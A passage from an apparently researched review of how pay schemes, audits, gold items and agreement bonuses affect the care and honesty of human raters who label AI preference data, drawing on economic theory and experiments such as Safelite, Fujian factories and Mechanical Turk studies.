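Honest answers earn less than four cents more than dishonest ones, and only because the company already knew how the two raters' opinions were related. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, most versions of the scheme also require the company to know how accurate the raters are, so they don't work when raters choose how hard to try. The uninformative equilibria are a bigger problem here. If all the other raters always pick the long answer, a rater who does the same earns 99 cents every time, more than they would if everyone were honest. Jurca and Faltings found payments that remove these equilibria, but to calculate them the company needs to know the full distribution of raters' opinions.

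**Subtracting blind agreement.** Dasgupta and Ghosh's own scheme pays for agreement on one task but deducts the agreement that the two raters' habits on other tasks would produce by chance. If f₁ and f₂ are the shares of other tasks on which each rater chose the first answer, the payment is

payment = (1 if they match, otherwise 0) − [f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

Two raters who always click the first answer match every time, but the formula subtracts the match rate expected by chance, which for them is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Raters who flip coins also earn nothing on average. If the company shuffles the order of the answers and two careful raters are each right 80% of the time, they match on 68% of tasks. Chance alone would give 50%, so with a $1 payment they each earn 18 cents per task on average.

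Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their scheme needs only a few raters per task and no predictions. If there is any chance that one of the raters on each task is honest and right more than half the time, careful and honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even if the company doesn't know who that rater is.

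The proof assumes that each task has a true answer, which rules out many questions of taste. It also assumes that a rater who makes the effort is right at least half the time, with the same accuracy on every task. Ordinary raters in the tax example are right about only 30% of the pairs with a hidden error, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. When the order is shuffled, the specialist loses 21 cents on average by choosing the short answer and gains 21 cents by choosing the long one.

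The result changes if the company records each label as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "first" or "second". Ordinary raters choose the shorter answer in 16% of all pairs but in 29% of pairs like this one, so the specialist gains 13 cents by choosing it and loses 13 cents by hiding the error. But the company would have to know in advance that length was the cue to correct for.

### Coordinating on a cheap cue

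Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, turned this difficulty into a general objection to earlier proofs, which assume that each rater has only one piece of information about a task. But students grading each other's essays can see the length, formatting and spelling at a glance, and have to work to find out whether the argument is good. Even if the easy information has nothing to do with quality, they can coordinate on it because they all see the same thing.

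Suppose raters always pick the longer answer, whether it appears first or second. With the order shuffled, they choose the first answer half the time, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula deducts 50 cents. They match every time, so they earn 50 cents per task after the deduction, compared with 18 cents for the careful raters, and they finish sooner. Recording whether raters chose the longer or shorter answer would stop this, but they could switch to picking the answer with bullet points or a confident tone.

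Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can avoid the problem if it pays raters only on the basis of one another's reports and doesn't need to know in advance how their opinions are distributed. For every such scheme, there are situations in which all the raters would earn more by coordinating on something other than careful judgement. The company can't distinguish the information it wants from other information that raters share. The proof doesn't cover Prelec's original scheme, which needs an infinite number of raters, or the original peer prediction scheme, which needs to know the distribution of opinions in advance. In laboratory tests of these schemes, participants reported honestly in some studies and colluded in another.

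Gao and colleagues recommend occasional checks against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who grades a few of the essays. They compare two schemes in which the company pays raters for agreeing with the trusted evaluator on the checked tasks. For unchecked tasks, it pays for agreement with other raters in the hybrid scheme and a flat amount in the simpler one.

The simpler scheme needs fewer checks. Suppose careful work costs a rater 10 cents' worth of effort per task, the trusted evaluator is always right, and the company pays $1 for matching the evaluator. A careful rater matches 80% of the time, and a rater who follows a cue unrelated to quality matches 50% of the time. Under the simpler scheme, careful work pays better once the company checks more than a third of tasks. If the company uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula on the unchecked tasks, it has to check about 68% before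 careful work pays better than following the cue as a group, because the cue-followers earn so much on unchecked tasks. Raising the pay for matching the evaluator to $10 lowers the required checks to about 3% and 13% of tasks.

Under the simpler scheme, a rater's pay doesn't depend on what other raters do, so raters have nothing to coordinate. Gao and colleagues report that a grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed for good incentives. Gao and colleagues show that the company needs more checks if it adds payments for agreement, though the checks are still not cheap.

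The remedy fails if the evaluator judges by length too. It also requires a fact about quality for the evaluator to find, and many preference tasks have no such fact.

### Checking raters against themselves

Liu and colleagues use each rater as their own check. The company shows a rater some pairs twice and counts how often the two labels agree. If the rater judges a share η of tasks carefully and guesses the rest, the chance that the two labels agree is

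½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

Here δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. With δ at 0.02, a fully careful rater agrees with themselves 99% of the time, a rater who is careful on 80% of tasks does so 89% of the time, and one who always guesses does so 50% of the time. The gap between the fully careful rater and the guesser is 49 percentage points, compared with two points for an expert audit where opinion splits 60 to 40.

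The model uses the same δ for every pair. A careful person may well change their mind about a close call, so the check probably works less well on difficult pairs than the formula predicts. Some raters may also remember their first answer and repeat it without reading the pair again.

In Liu and colleagues' model of contracts, the company's shortfall from not seeing effort directly shrinks as the number of checks, n, increases, at a rate that depends on the contract:

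- With a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the share of checks passed, the shortfall is proportional to 1 / (I × n).
- With a binary contract, which pays a bonus above a pass mark and nothing extra below it, the shortfall is proportional to 1 / √(I × n × log n).

I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about the rater's effort. It equals c² / (1 − c²η²). For repeated pairs, c is 1 − δ, and for expert audits it is the agreement measure from the previous section. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can shrink the shortfall faster than the linear one by more than a constant factor.

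If the company wants raters to be careful on 90% of tasks, I is about 4.3 for a repeated pair. For an expert audit, it is about 0.61 when opinion splits 90 to 10 and 0.0016 when it splits 60 to 40. So the company would need about seven times as many expert audits as repeated pairs in the clear case, and about 2,700 times as many in the close one. In Liu and colleagues' calculations on real preference datasets, repeated pairs also had the biggest advantage where most choices were close.

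The shortfall exists because the raters in the model dislike uncertain pay, and the company has to compensate them for it. If raters cared only about their average pay, a linear contract would reach the ideal with any number of checks, but the amounts could be absurd. Suppose judging a whole batch of tasks carefully takes effort that the rater values at $10, judging part of it carefully takes proportionally less, and the rater expects to earn $20 for the batch. With expert audits on 60–40 pairs, the base payment would have to be minus $240, and pay would have to rise by $500 between a score of 0% and a score of 100%. A careful rater would score 52% on average and earn $20, but one who scored 48% by bad luck would earn nothing. With repeated pairs, the base payment would be close to zero and pay would rise by about $20.

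### Why effort settles near the pass mark

On a binary contract, more checks make a rater's score more reliable, so the rater can safely make less effort and still expect to reach the pass mark. Suppose the company pays a bonus to anyone who passes at least 80% of checks. With 20 checks, a rater who normally passes 90% gets the bonus about 96% of the time, and needs that margin in case of bad luck. With 500 checks, a rater who normally passes 83% gets it about 97% of the time.

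Liu and colleagues show this by looking at how much a little more care adds to the chance of a bonus. It adds a lot near the pass mark and almost nothing far above it, so a rater stops just above the mark, where the gain no longer justifies more effort. The gap between the rater's level and the mark shrinks roughly in line with √(log n / n), where n is the number of checks, so going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts it to about a seventh.

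*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) finds the same effect for a wider range of tests. As the number of checks grows, the rater's effort moves towards the boundary between passing and failing. A company that wants to keep effort at a fixed level has to adjust the pass mark and the payments as it adds checks. The researchers also tried gold items on 90 people recruited through Prolific.

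This is also why the shortfall shrinks so slowly under a binary contract when raters can choose any level of effort, since they can always do slightly less. Frick, Iijima and Ishii had shown that it shrinks exponentially when workers can choose only from a fixed list of effort levels, because the company can set the mark between two of them.

The same reasoning should apply to a platform that removes raters whose quality score falls below a threshold, as long as the raters know the threshold and roughly know their own score. Many probably don't, and a rater who is unsure of the threshold has reason to stay further above it. A linear contract pays the same for every extra match, so raters have no threshold to settle near. But it also rewards them for matching the reviewer on every audited label, even when they think the reviewer is wrong.

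### Careless raters who only guess

Liu, Cai and colleagues use the same coin-flipping model of carelessness as Liu and colleagues, and also a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which carelessness shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores. In this version, a fully careful rater would pick an answer with a two-point lead 88% of the time, and a rater half as careful would pick it 73% of the time.

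Neither version includes a rater who predicts the reviewer's answer. Such a rater can match the reviewer on 60% of 60–40 pairs, which by Liu and colleagues' formula would mean that they had judged 500% of the tasks carefully. The company would mistake them for an excellent rater, and a linear contract would pay them more than a careful one.

In the model, a high score is also a sign of care because raters have no other way to earn one. The results about contracts therefore show how to stop raters from guessing, but are of little use for stopping them from conforming.

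Hao and Duan, in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), model raters who misreport on purpose. As Liu and colleagues describe it, these raters exaggerate or disguise their preferences to pull the combined result towards what they want, and the company tries to learn over many rounds which rater is the most accurate. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour their own political views might behave like this. A rater trying to keep an account instead gains by hiding their own views and giving the reviewer's.

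## Experiments on pay per task and time limits

Theory predicts that workers on a piece rate will work faster and take less care where their employer can't see it. Economists have tested both predictions on real workers, mostly in jobs unrelated to AI. There is good evidence that workers speed up, but whether they take less care depends on whether the employer can trace bad work to the person who did it, and on whether workers believe it can.

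### Windscreens that come back

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) studied Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995 the company gradually moved its installers from an hourly wage to a piece rate of about $20 per pane. It also guaranteed them about $11 an hour, close to the old wage, so they still earned roughly their usual pay in a slow week. The data cover 3,707 installers over 19 months, and most of them worked under both systems.

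Installers fitted 2.69 panes per eight-hour day on the hourly wage and 3.23 on the piece rate. After adjusting for season and year, Lazear estimated in the working paper that output rose by 36%. Individual installers fitted about 20% more after the switch, and the rest of the gain came largely from changes in who worked there, as productive installers became less likely to leave. The journal version, Lazear (2000), gives a 44% increase. Much of the difference probably arises because Lazear treated a 0.36 increase in the logarithm of output as 36% in the working paper, when it corresponds to about 43%.

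Safelite could reward speed because a badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon afterwards, and the company knows who fitted it. The installer had to refit it unpaid and buy the replacement glass before getting any more paid jobs. Under another arrangement, a random colleague in the same shop did the repair, also unpaid, and knew who had fitted the windscreen. *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) lists Safelite among the cases where quality under a piece rate was about the same as under flat pay.

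In effect, Safelite's customers audited every job for free. In the worked example from the section on economic theory, a company that audited 5% of tasks needed a penalty of $333 to make careful rating pay, even with a reviewer who always checked the facts. If it could audit every task, a penalty of about $17 would be enough. But a careless preference label doesn't fail visibly like a badly installed windshield, so no customer reports it.

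Pay per task can also change who does the work. At Safelite, installers who were fast but careless soon lost money, so those who prospered were fast and competent. A company that rewards raters for volume but checks their work less strictly than Safelite did may attract and keep those who read least.

### Clocks that nobody could trace

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied five firms in Fujian, China, that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. They chose these firms because managers inspected the products lightly and could not tell which worker had made the bad ones. The researchers offered 126 workers an output bonus worth about 40% of their base pay. They also hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

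The bonus raised output per hour by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The defect increase is relative, so a factory where 2% of clocks were faulty would have ended up with about 3.4%. It would still have produced about 14% more good clocks per hour than before, and it could have discarded the faulty ones it found. A company that trains a model on preference labels usually can't tell which ones are bad, so it can't accept more errors in exchange for speed and discard them later.

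The result was very different for workers on different base pay:

- Workers on a flat hourly wage raised their output by 29.0% when the bonus arrived, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%.
- Workers already on a piece rate raised their output by only 3.7%, and the change in their defect rate was not statistically significant.

The published version, Hong and colleagues (2018), also finds a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat pay. The researchers explain this by saying that people on piece rates were already working close to their limit. Piece rates may still harm quality, since those workers may already have been cutting the corners that the bonus tempted the others to cut. The flat-pay result is the better guide for a company that moves its raters from hourly pay to pay per task, and the piece-rate result is the better guide for one that adds a volume bonus to an existing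 piece rate.

Hong and colleagues also describe two studies that show how much visibility matters. Hossain and List had earlier offered a similar bonus in one of the same factories, for tasks whose quality the managers could see, and found no loss of quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees of the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports before a deadline. The referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

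Refereeing is more like rating than assembling clocks is, because referees read something and give an opinion on it. But referees are established academics with a reputation to protect with the editor. A freelance rater whom the company knows only by an account number is more like the participants in the anonymous half of that experiment.

In the Fujian experiment, a letter of encouragement with no money attached raised output by 9%, and the effect lasted throughout. People work differently when they feel noticed, so a company that told its raters it was studying how carefully they work would probably see them take more care than usual.

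### A piece rate that improved quality

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues got the opposite result from Hong and colleagues. They hired 66 people through a temporary employment agency to pack fundraising letters for a charity, a ten-hour job spread over two days. Half the sessions paid a flat $9 an hour, and the other half paid $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. Both hourly rates rose by 25 cents in the second year. The workers had to match each letter to its address label, add the right enclosures, and check the address against a long list so that nobody received two letters. Nobody told them it was an experiment, and the assistants who counted the errors didn't know which group had packed which envelope.

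| Average result | Flat wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes packed per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Critical errors per 100 envelopes, such as the wrong address | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Lesser packing errors per 100 envelopes | 47 | 35 |
| Errors in checking the address list, per 100 envelopes | 49 | 20 |

Workers on the piece rate were no faster and made fewer mistakes. The difference in lesser packing errors could be chance, and the difference in critical errors becomes only marginally significant after adjusting for age, education and similar factors. The difference in the address check is the most reliable. It is also the most surprising, because this was the slow, dull part of the job and workers had reason to think nobody would look at it closely.

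Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain this by what the workers could infer from their pay. An employer who counts each person's envelopes can probably check them as well, so it is safer to be careful. This follows Bénabou and Tirole's theory that people read an incentive as information about whoever offers it. A simpler explanation is that the workers were grateful for the piece rate, which came to about $10.60 an hour, well above the flat wage. The researchers therefore ran a separate field experiment on generous pay, and a laboratory experiment in which students played managers and workers for 40 rounds.

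In the laboratory, a quarter of the managers could always detect poor work and fine the worker for it, while the others never could. The managers who could detect it could also offer a piece rate at no cost, while the rest had to pay to offer one. In one version the manager chose the pay scheme, so a piece rate was a sign that the manager could check quality. In the other, a computer chose at random, so workers could infer nothing from the scheme. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues conclude that the experiments together support their explanation.

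A new rater may reason in the same way and assume that if the platform records the minutes spent on each task, somebody also reads the answers. The effect should then last as long as the rater believes this. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues note that workers would need much longer than two days on the job to learn at first hand that the checks were weak. They cite a study by Johnson and colleagues in which workers had that experience and the piece rate lowered quality.

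### More money, bonuses and bundles

Researchers who study online work have mostly used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments. In two experiments there, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. The better-paid workers also believed their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. Beck cites seven other studies that had similar findings. He adds that pay may affect who takes part, which can be hard to separate from its effect on how they work.

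More pay can improve quality when it isn't tied to volume. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Slonim in which people who received a generous flat wage for data entry did no more work than others but did it better. Unlike a higher flat wage, a higher piece rate gives workers more reason to hurry through the current task to get to the next one.

Mason and Watts also found that a quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. Their quota paid workers for each completed word puzzle, while the piece rate paid for each word found, so workers on the quota had a reason to keep looking for the last, difficult words. This result isn't evidence for throughput quotas, which require a set number of tasks an hour and so give raters a reason to stop looking.

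In *Pay It Backward*, Ikeda and Bernstein (2016) changed only the timing of payments. In their 20-day experiment, 300 people answered short surveys on their phones. Those paid after every ten tasks completed about 8% more tasks than those paid after each one. A platform could use this to get more work out of raters at the same rate, but the study measured how many tasks people did and provides little evidence about how carefully they did them.

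Employers can also pay bonuses for quality. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) reports two further Mechanical Turk experiments, in which the size of a performance bonus affected neither quality nor effort, but changing the bonus between two tasks of the same type affected both. People seem to judge a bonus against the last one they were offered, so raising bonuses may improve work where consistently high bonuses would not.

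Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses improved quality on tasks where extra effort could produce a better result, but not on others. Bonuses helped with proofreading, where a second reading finds more mistakes. They can't help with a task that people already do as well as they can. Beck offers the same explanation for the mixed results in this field, and adds that some bonuses were too small to justify the extra work. He also points out that a bonus for accuracy can be unfair to people who happen to get harder items.

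By this standard, a bonus should help a rater who compares two explanations of a tax rule, because another ten minutes may reveal that one relies on a repealed law. It should help much less with comparing two condolence letters. The company also has to identify the better work before it can pay for it. It could do this for the tax question with a gold item, covered in the next section, but for the letters it would have to pay for agreement with another person's judgement.

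Beck describes an experiment by Chandler and Kapelner in which some people were told that their labels would help medical research, while others were given no explanation or told that the labels would be thrown away. More people took part when they knew of the medical purpose, and they did more work and did it better. Raters who don't know which model they are training, or why, lack this non-financial motive.

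### When more time helps

Time limits did not lower the quality of judgements in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016). Maddalena and colleagues asked online workers whether documents were relevant to a search query, giving some a time limit and others none, and compared their answers with those of experts. The best results came from workers who had about 25 to 30 seconds per document. A likely reason is that a document's title and opening lines usually show whether it is relevant, so workers who read further learn little more and may lose concentration.

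Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers to rate short stories, some written by people and some by a language model. The teachers rated the human stories higher. The Mechanical Turk workers could not tell the two apart, even though the researchers had admitted only workers with good records. The workers' ratings improved when they saw a human story and a machine's story side by side. That is encouraging for preference tasks, which show raters two answers.

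The experiment didn't vary the time allowed, so it can't show that haste was the cause. Teachers also have more practice in reading stories critically, and they may have cared more about the task. The language models of 2021 often wrote stories that stopped making sense within a few paragraphs, which a reasonably attentive reader would notice. Today's models seldom do this, and their mistakes are more often a single wrong fact in an otherwise good answer. These faults are harder to spot, so hurrying probably harms raters' judgements more than it did in 2021.

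What separates the two tasks is how much a person learns by continuing to read. The earlier worked example can put a price on this. A rater there needs 5 minutes to judge by a surface cue and 15 to check the facts. Suppose a company allows the extra ten minutes on 100 pairs, or 1,000 minutes in total:

- If the cue and the facts agree on 98% of pairs, the extra time corrects two labels, at a cost of 500 minutes each.
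- If they agree on 80%, it corrects 20 labels, at 50 minutes each.

At $20 an hour, a corrected label costs about $167 in the first case and $17 in the second, so a short time allowance makes sense only for the first kind of work. But a single project may contain both kinds, and nobody can tell which pairs need more time until someone has spent it. An allowance based on the average task will be too short for the pairs where checking matters most.

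Beck found that the longer people labelled tweets, the less likely they were to call one hateful or offensive. The effect was small, and it might reflect fatigue or practice. Lazear cites a study of tree planters in British Columbia who planted more on a piece rate but tired more quickly. If raters tire in the same way, labels from the end of a long day of piecework will be worse than those from the morning but cost the same.

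### When one answer takes more work than the other

People's answers can change when one answer takes slightly more work than the others. In an experiment by Beck and others, people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' carbon emissions reports. Course slides by Eckman and colleagues show a typical item, in which the table gives 533 and the AI's answer is 523. Some people only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to type in the correct ones. The second group flagged fewer of the errors.

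Correcting the AI's figure meant typing a three-digit number, which takes a few seconds, while approving it took no typing, so the errors were always towards accepting what the AI had written. People who were more sceptical of AI made fewer of these errors.

Many rating tasks require more work for one judgement than for another. If a platform asks for a written reason only when a rater calls one answer much better, a rater paid per task will be tempted to call it slightly better. Similarly, where reviewers must justify each rejection in writing, as at Claru, approving an item is quicker, so a tired reviewer has a reason to approve doubtful work. Companies could easily remove the temptation by asking for the same amount of writing for every decision.

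Asking raters for optional explanations may not work for long. Beck cites a study in which workers who had done at least 20 tasks were less likely than newcomers to spend time on an optional explanation.

### Letting a language model do the task

A rater paid per task can now save more time by giving the whole task to a chatbot than by skimming it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical research. They recorded the workers' keystrokes, trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study with other colleagues, they found that around 30% had used one. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut this share by about half.

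Both estimates come from writing tasks, where a language model saves the most effort. Choosing between two answers takes one click, and a rater can cheat by guessing. But audits catch guessing, and many projects also require a written explanation. A chatbot can supply both a plausible choice and an explanation, so raters are probably more tempted to use one when a company demands more justification.

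The figures from 2023 are also old, because language models have since become much better and software agents can now fill in online forms on their own. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gordon and others, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which looks for such agents among the participants that several companies supply for online research. Survey participants and contracted raters are different groups, and a company that pays for expert judgement usually verifies who its raters are. Identity checks make it harder for outsiders to get in, but they don't stop a verified expert from pasting the question into a chatbot.

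The harm done by raters who secretly use language models depends on the task. According to Eckman and colleagues, models agree well with people on narrow, structured tasks and have beaten online workers on some of them, so a rater who uses one might improve the labels. But models can fail on subjective or ambiguous tasks, and they share some human biases, including a preference for the first option in a list. A company that wants to know what people prefer gains nothing from answers a rater copied from a chatbot, which it could have bought directly for much less.

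The usual checks may also miss raters who consult a model. Raters who consult the same model will tend to make the same mistakes and agree with one another, which raises their consensus scores. If the model gives the same verdict each time, a rater who copies it would also pass the repeated-pair test that Liu and colleagues propose.

### From a two-day job to months of contract work

When researchers randomly assign people to pay schemes, any sizeable difference in speed or errors probably comes from the scheme. An experiment lasting a few minutes on Mechanical Turk can show whether people work faster for money, or whether they skip a step that takes extra typing.

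The effects of pay per task can grow over months of contract work as people learn. Lazear estimated that the piece rate raised output by 29% at first and by 55% after a year, apparently because installers found ways to work faster or harder. Some of that growth may have come from slower installers leaving. An experiment that ended in the first week would have missed most of the additional gain, and a short experiment on raters might miss shortcuts that take weeks to discover.

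Raters in a long project also have more to lose. Someone who does one task on Mechanical Turk risks a few cents and a small mark against their record, while a contractor who depends on one platform for rent risks months of income. That might make the contractor more careful, or more anxious to please. Ten-minute experiments don't expose participants to that risk, and even Safelite's installers had a guaranteed wage.

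Short experiments reveal least about whether raters learn to predict a reviewer's decisions. To do that, raters need to learn the reviewer's habits, and a worker who does one batch of tasks for an anonymous researcher has no chance to. When such workers become careless under a piece rate, they skim or guess, and the experiments measure that carelessness. A finding that a piece rate did no harm in a single session is therefore little evidence about whether raters would learn to conform after six months.

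None of these studies paid people to compare chatbot answers, so the effects on preference labels may not be the same size. A company could adapt the Fujian design to measure them. It could randomly assign raters to hourly pay or a piece rate for several months, give both groups the same pairs, and have experts secretly check a sample of the labels without knowing who made them. If it also recorded how often the labels matched the ordinary reviewer's, it could see whether raters in either group were starting to agree more with the reviewer and less with the experts.

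## Experiments on gold items and pay for agreement

The experiments in the previous section mostly changed how people were paid for output. In others, researchers paid people for passing a check, such as matching an expert, matching another worker or answering a gold item correctly. Such a bonus may lead people to work harder to find the right answer (effort), give the answer they expect from the other person (conformity), or pass the check and neglect the rest of the work (gaming). A rise in measured accuracy doesn't always show which of these happened, so the details of each task matter.

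### Matching an expert, a colleague or the majority

Harris ran the experiment closest to a reviewer audit. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) describes how workers on Mechanical Turk scored, from 1 to 5, how well job applications fitted a job description. Harris compared their scores with those of an experienced human resources expert, and either rewarded workers for agreeing or punished them for disagreeing. The incentives significantly affected accuracy, and bonuses worked best.

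"Accuracy" here meant agreement with the same kind of expert who decided the bonus. A worker who read each application closely would probably score higher, but so would a worker who guessed that recruiters dislike gaps between jobs. Harris's workers had little chance to learn the expert's tastes, so effort is the more likely explanation. A rater who has received notes from one reviewer for six months has had more chance to learn that reviewer's tastes.

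Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tried many more schemes, some financial and some social, on untrained people who classified the content of a website. The workers did better than chance overall, but their results depended heavily on the question's difficulty. The most accurate workers had a financial incentive and were also asked to think about how other people would answer. Faltings and colleagues report that Shaw, Horton and Chen concluded that thinking about other people's answers makes workers more objective.

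Having raters report what they think a typical person would say is good for a question like "does this page contain advertising?", where a worker's personal quirks only get in the way. It is less clearly good for preference labels, because a company that wants to know how many people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one loses that information if each rater reports their guess at the typical preference.

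Huang and Fu (2013) asked people to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words and paid a bonus if the count matched that of one randomly chosen worker. This improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching a gold answer did. Rao, Huang and Fu (2013), in *What Will Others Choose?*, got a similar result with maps. Workers saw a camera's view of a place and had to find the spot on a map, sometimes with too few clues to be sure. One group could earn a reward for coming close enough to the true location, and the other for coming close to where most workers had pointed. The second group was consistently more accurate, and its answers were less scattered.

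Paying people to match the popular answer produced more accurate answers than paying them for accuracy, which seems odd. One possible reason is that people paid for accuracy may back a hunch, while people paid for matching others look for the spot that the visible clues best support. If nobody has private knowledge of the place, that spot is also the best guess. This explanation is speculation, and Rao, Huang and Fu (2014) say in a later summary, *How a Majority Vote Reward Scheme Can Improve Human Computation*, that they had too little data to fully understand one of their results.

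In both the noun-counting and map tasks, two strangers who skip the work have no obvious answer to settle on, so the easiest way to match is for both to do the task properly. Faltings and colleagues note as a limitation that earlier studies of agreement bonuses used tasks whose possible answers were about equally likely. Preference tasks often do have an obvious answer, because one response is usually longer or more polished and every rater can see which.

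### A hint that everyone can see

Faltings and colleagues built a task with such a shortcut. Workers on Mechanical Turk counted the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a picture of a crowd, which showed 34 of these devices. The researchers told some workers that pictures like this had 60 devices on average, told others 34, and gave the rest no number. They ran two batches of 50 tasks for each combination of hint and bonus, and discarded answers from anyone who had seen the picture before.

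The table gives the distance between the workers' average count and the true count.

| Bonus | No hint | Hint of 60 (wrong) | Hint of 34 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| For "a reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| For matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| For matching, with more for a surprising match | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

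The wrong hint raised the error from about 1 to more than 5. The answers shifted towards 60 without bunching there, so workers didn't simply copy the hint. They seem to have counted but still been influenced by it, much as a rater might read both answers and still favour the longer one. The error is systematic, so adding workers wouldn't reduce it.

A bonus for matching another worker did best when there was no hint. With the wrong hint, the error was 3.34 with the bonus and 5.63 without one, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The bonus gives a worker no reason to resist the hint if the other worker has seen it too.

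The fourth row is the scheme the researchers were testing, the peer truth serum. It pays for a match, but pays more when the matching answer is rare:

payment = c / R(x) if the two answers match, otherwise 0

R(x) is the share of earlier answers, on similar tasks, that were x, and c sets the size of the payment. In the experiment, the researchers simplified this to one cent for a match close to the current average count and six cents for a match anywhere else. The error fell to 0.80, significantly lower than with no bonus (p = 0.009). It was also lower than with the ordinary matching bonus, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

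The scheme would also help the tax specialist from the section on paying for agreement, who has spotted an error in the long answer but expects only 29% of ordinary raters to choose the short one. Ordinary raters choose the shorter answer in 16% of all pairs. If c is $1, the specialist would earn an average of $1.81 (0.29 / 0.16) for an honest label and 85 cents (0.71 / 0.84) for hiding the error. A rater who hasn't looked at the pair expects $1 from either choice, so the scheme removes the advantage of always clicking "longer".

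There are several reasons to be careful with the experimental result. It comes from a single picture, and the researchers ran the schemes one after another, so different people may have taken part in each. When they paid a flat one cent instead of five, with no bonus, the error with the wrong hint was 2.84, lower than with the matching bonus. If cutting pay can halve the error, either the measure is very noisy or pay affects who takes part. The peer truth serum still did better than the flat one-cent payment, but by a much smaller margin.

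The payment rule may also have given workers reason to suspect that the average was wrong, because a match away from the average paid six times as much. If that were the whole explanation, the rule should have pushed people away from the right answer when the hint was 34, but it didn't detectably do so.

Faltings and colleagues acknowledge that the company has to know the likely bias before it can set the payments. A company can count how often raters choose the longer answer, but it will find it harder to count how often they choose the more confident one. Raters who learn that choosing longer answers no longer earns them more can also switch to another cue.

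### When the payment rule confuses people

The Bayesian truth serum, which asks people to predict others' answers as well as give their own, had the largest error in two of the three columns and the second largest in the other. Under the truth serum, 28.5% of workers called the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes, and 78% found the instructions clear, compared with 95%. The researchers explained the scheme with the same wording that Shaw, Horton and Chen used.

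The Bayesian truth serum has worked better elsewhere. John and colleagues (2012) asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had used questionable research practices. More of them admitted it when this scheme set the incentive than in a comparison group. Nobody could check the answers, so the researchers had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty, which seems reasonable when the admission is embarrassing.

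The psychologists already knew the answer and only had to be willing to give it, whereas the people counting phones had to find the answer while the extra question about other workers divided their attention. Rating a pair of chatbot answers is more like counting phones in this respect, especially with a timer running.

The vague bonus also did badly. People promised extra money for "a reasonable count" had larger errors than people with no bonus in all three columns, and the difference was significant when the hint was right (p = 0.011). It is hard to see why a correct hint would make things so much worse, so this may be noise. Still, a platform can't assume that promising rewards for "high-quality work" without defining it will help.

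### Players who learn to agree

People paid for agreement can also learn to stop reporting what they see. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014), with 1,988 Mechanical Turk players in 861 games. Players took the role of children collecting sweets on Halloween. In each round the computer picked one of two types of house, with equal chance, and secretly gave each player a sweet from it. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and otherwise they gave out gummy bears. Each player then told a clown which sweet they had received, and could lie. The clown paid them according to what the other players had claimed.

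Players couldn't talk to one another, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. In the first version of the game, three players each had their claim compared with that of one other player, chosen at random:

- If both claimed M&M's, the player earned $1.50.
- If both claimed gummy bears, the player earned $1.20.
- A player who claimed gummy bears against M&M's earned 30 cents, and one who claimed M&M's against gummy bears earned 10 cents.

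If everyone told the truth, they would earn an average of 91 cents a round, and nobody could gain by being the only one to lie. If everyone always claimed M&M's, they would all earn $1.50 and the clown would learn nothing. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to it. Players earned an average of $1.13 a round.

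The researchers then changed the payments to make this kind of agreement less attractive.

| Payment rule | Games that ended with players coordinating on fixed claims | Games that ended with everyone truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | about 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Matching on either sweet pays the same | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, and everyone making the same claim is no longer stable | under 5% | none |
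| Four players, and everyone making the same claim pays 15 cents, compared with 50 for honesty | under 2% | none |

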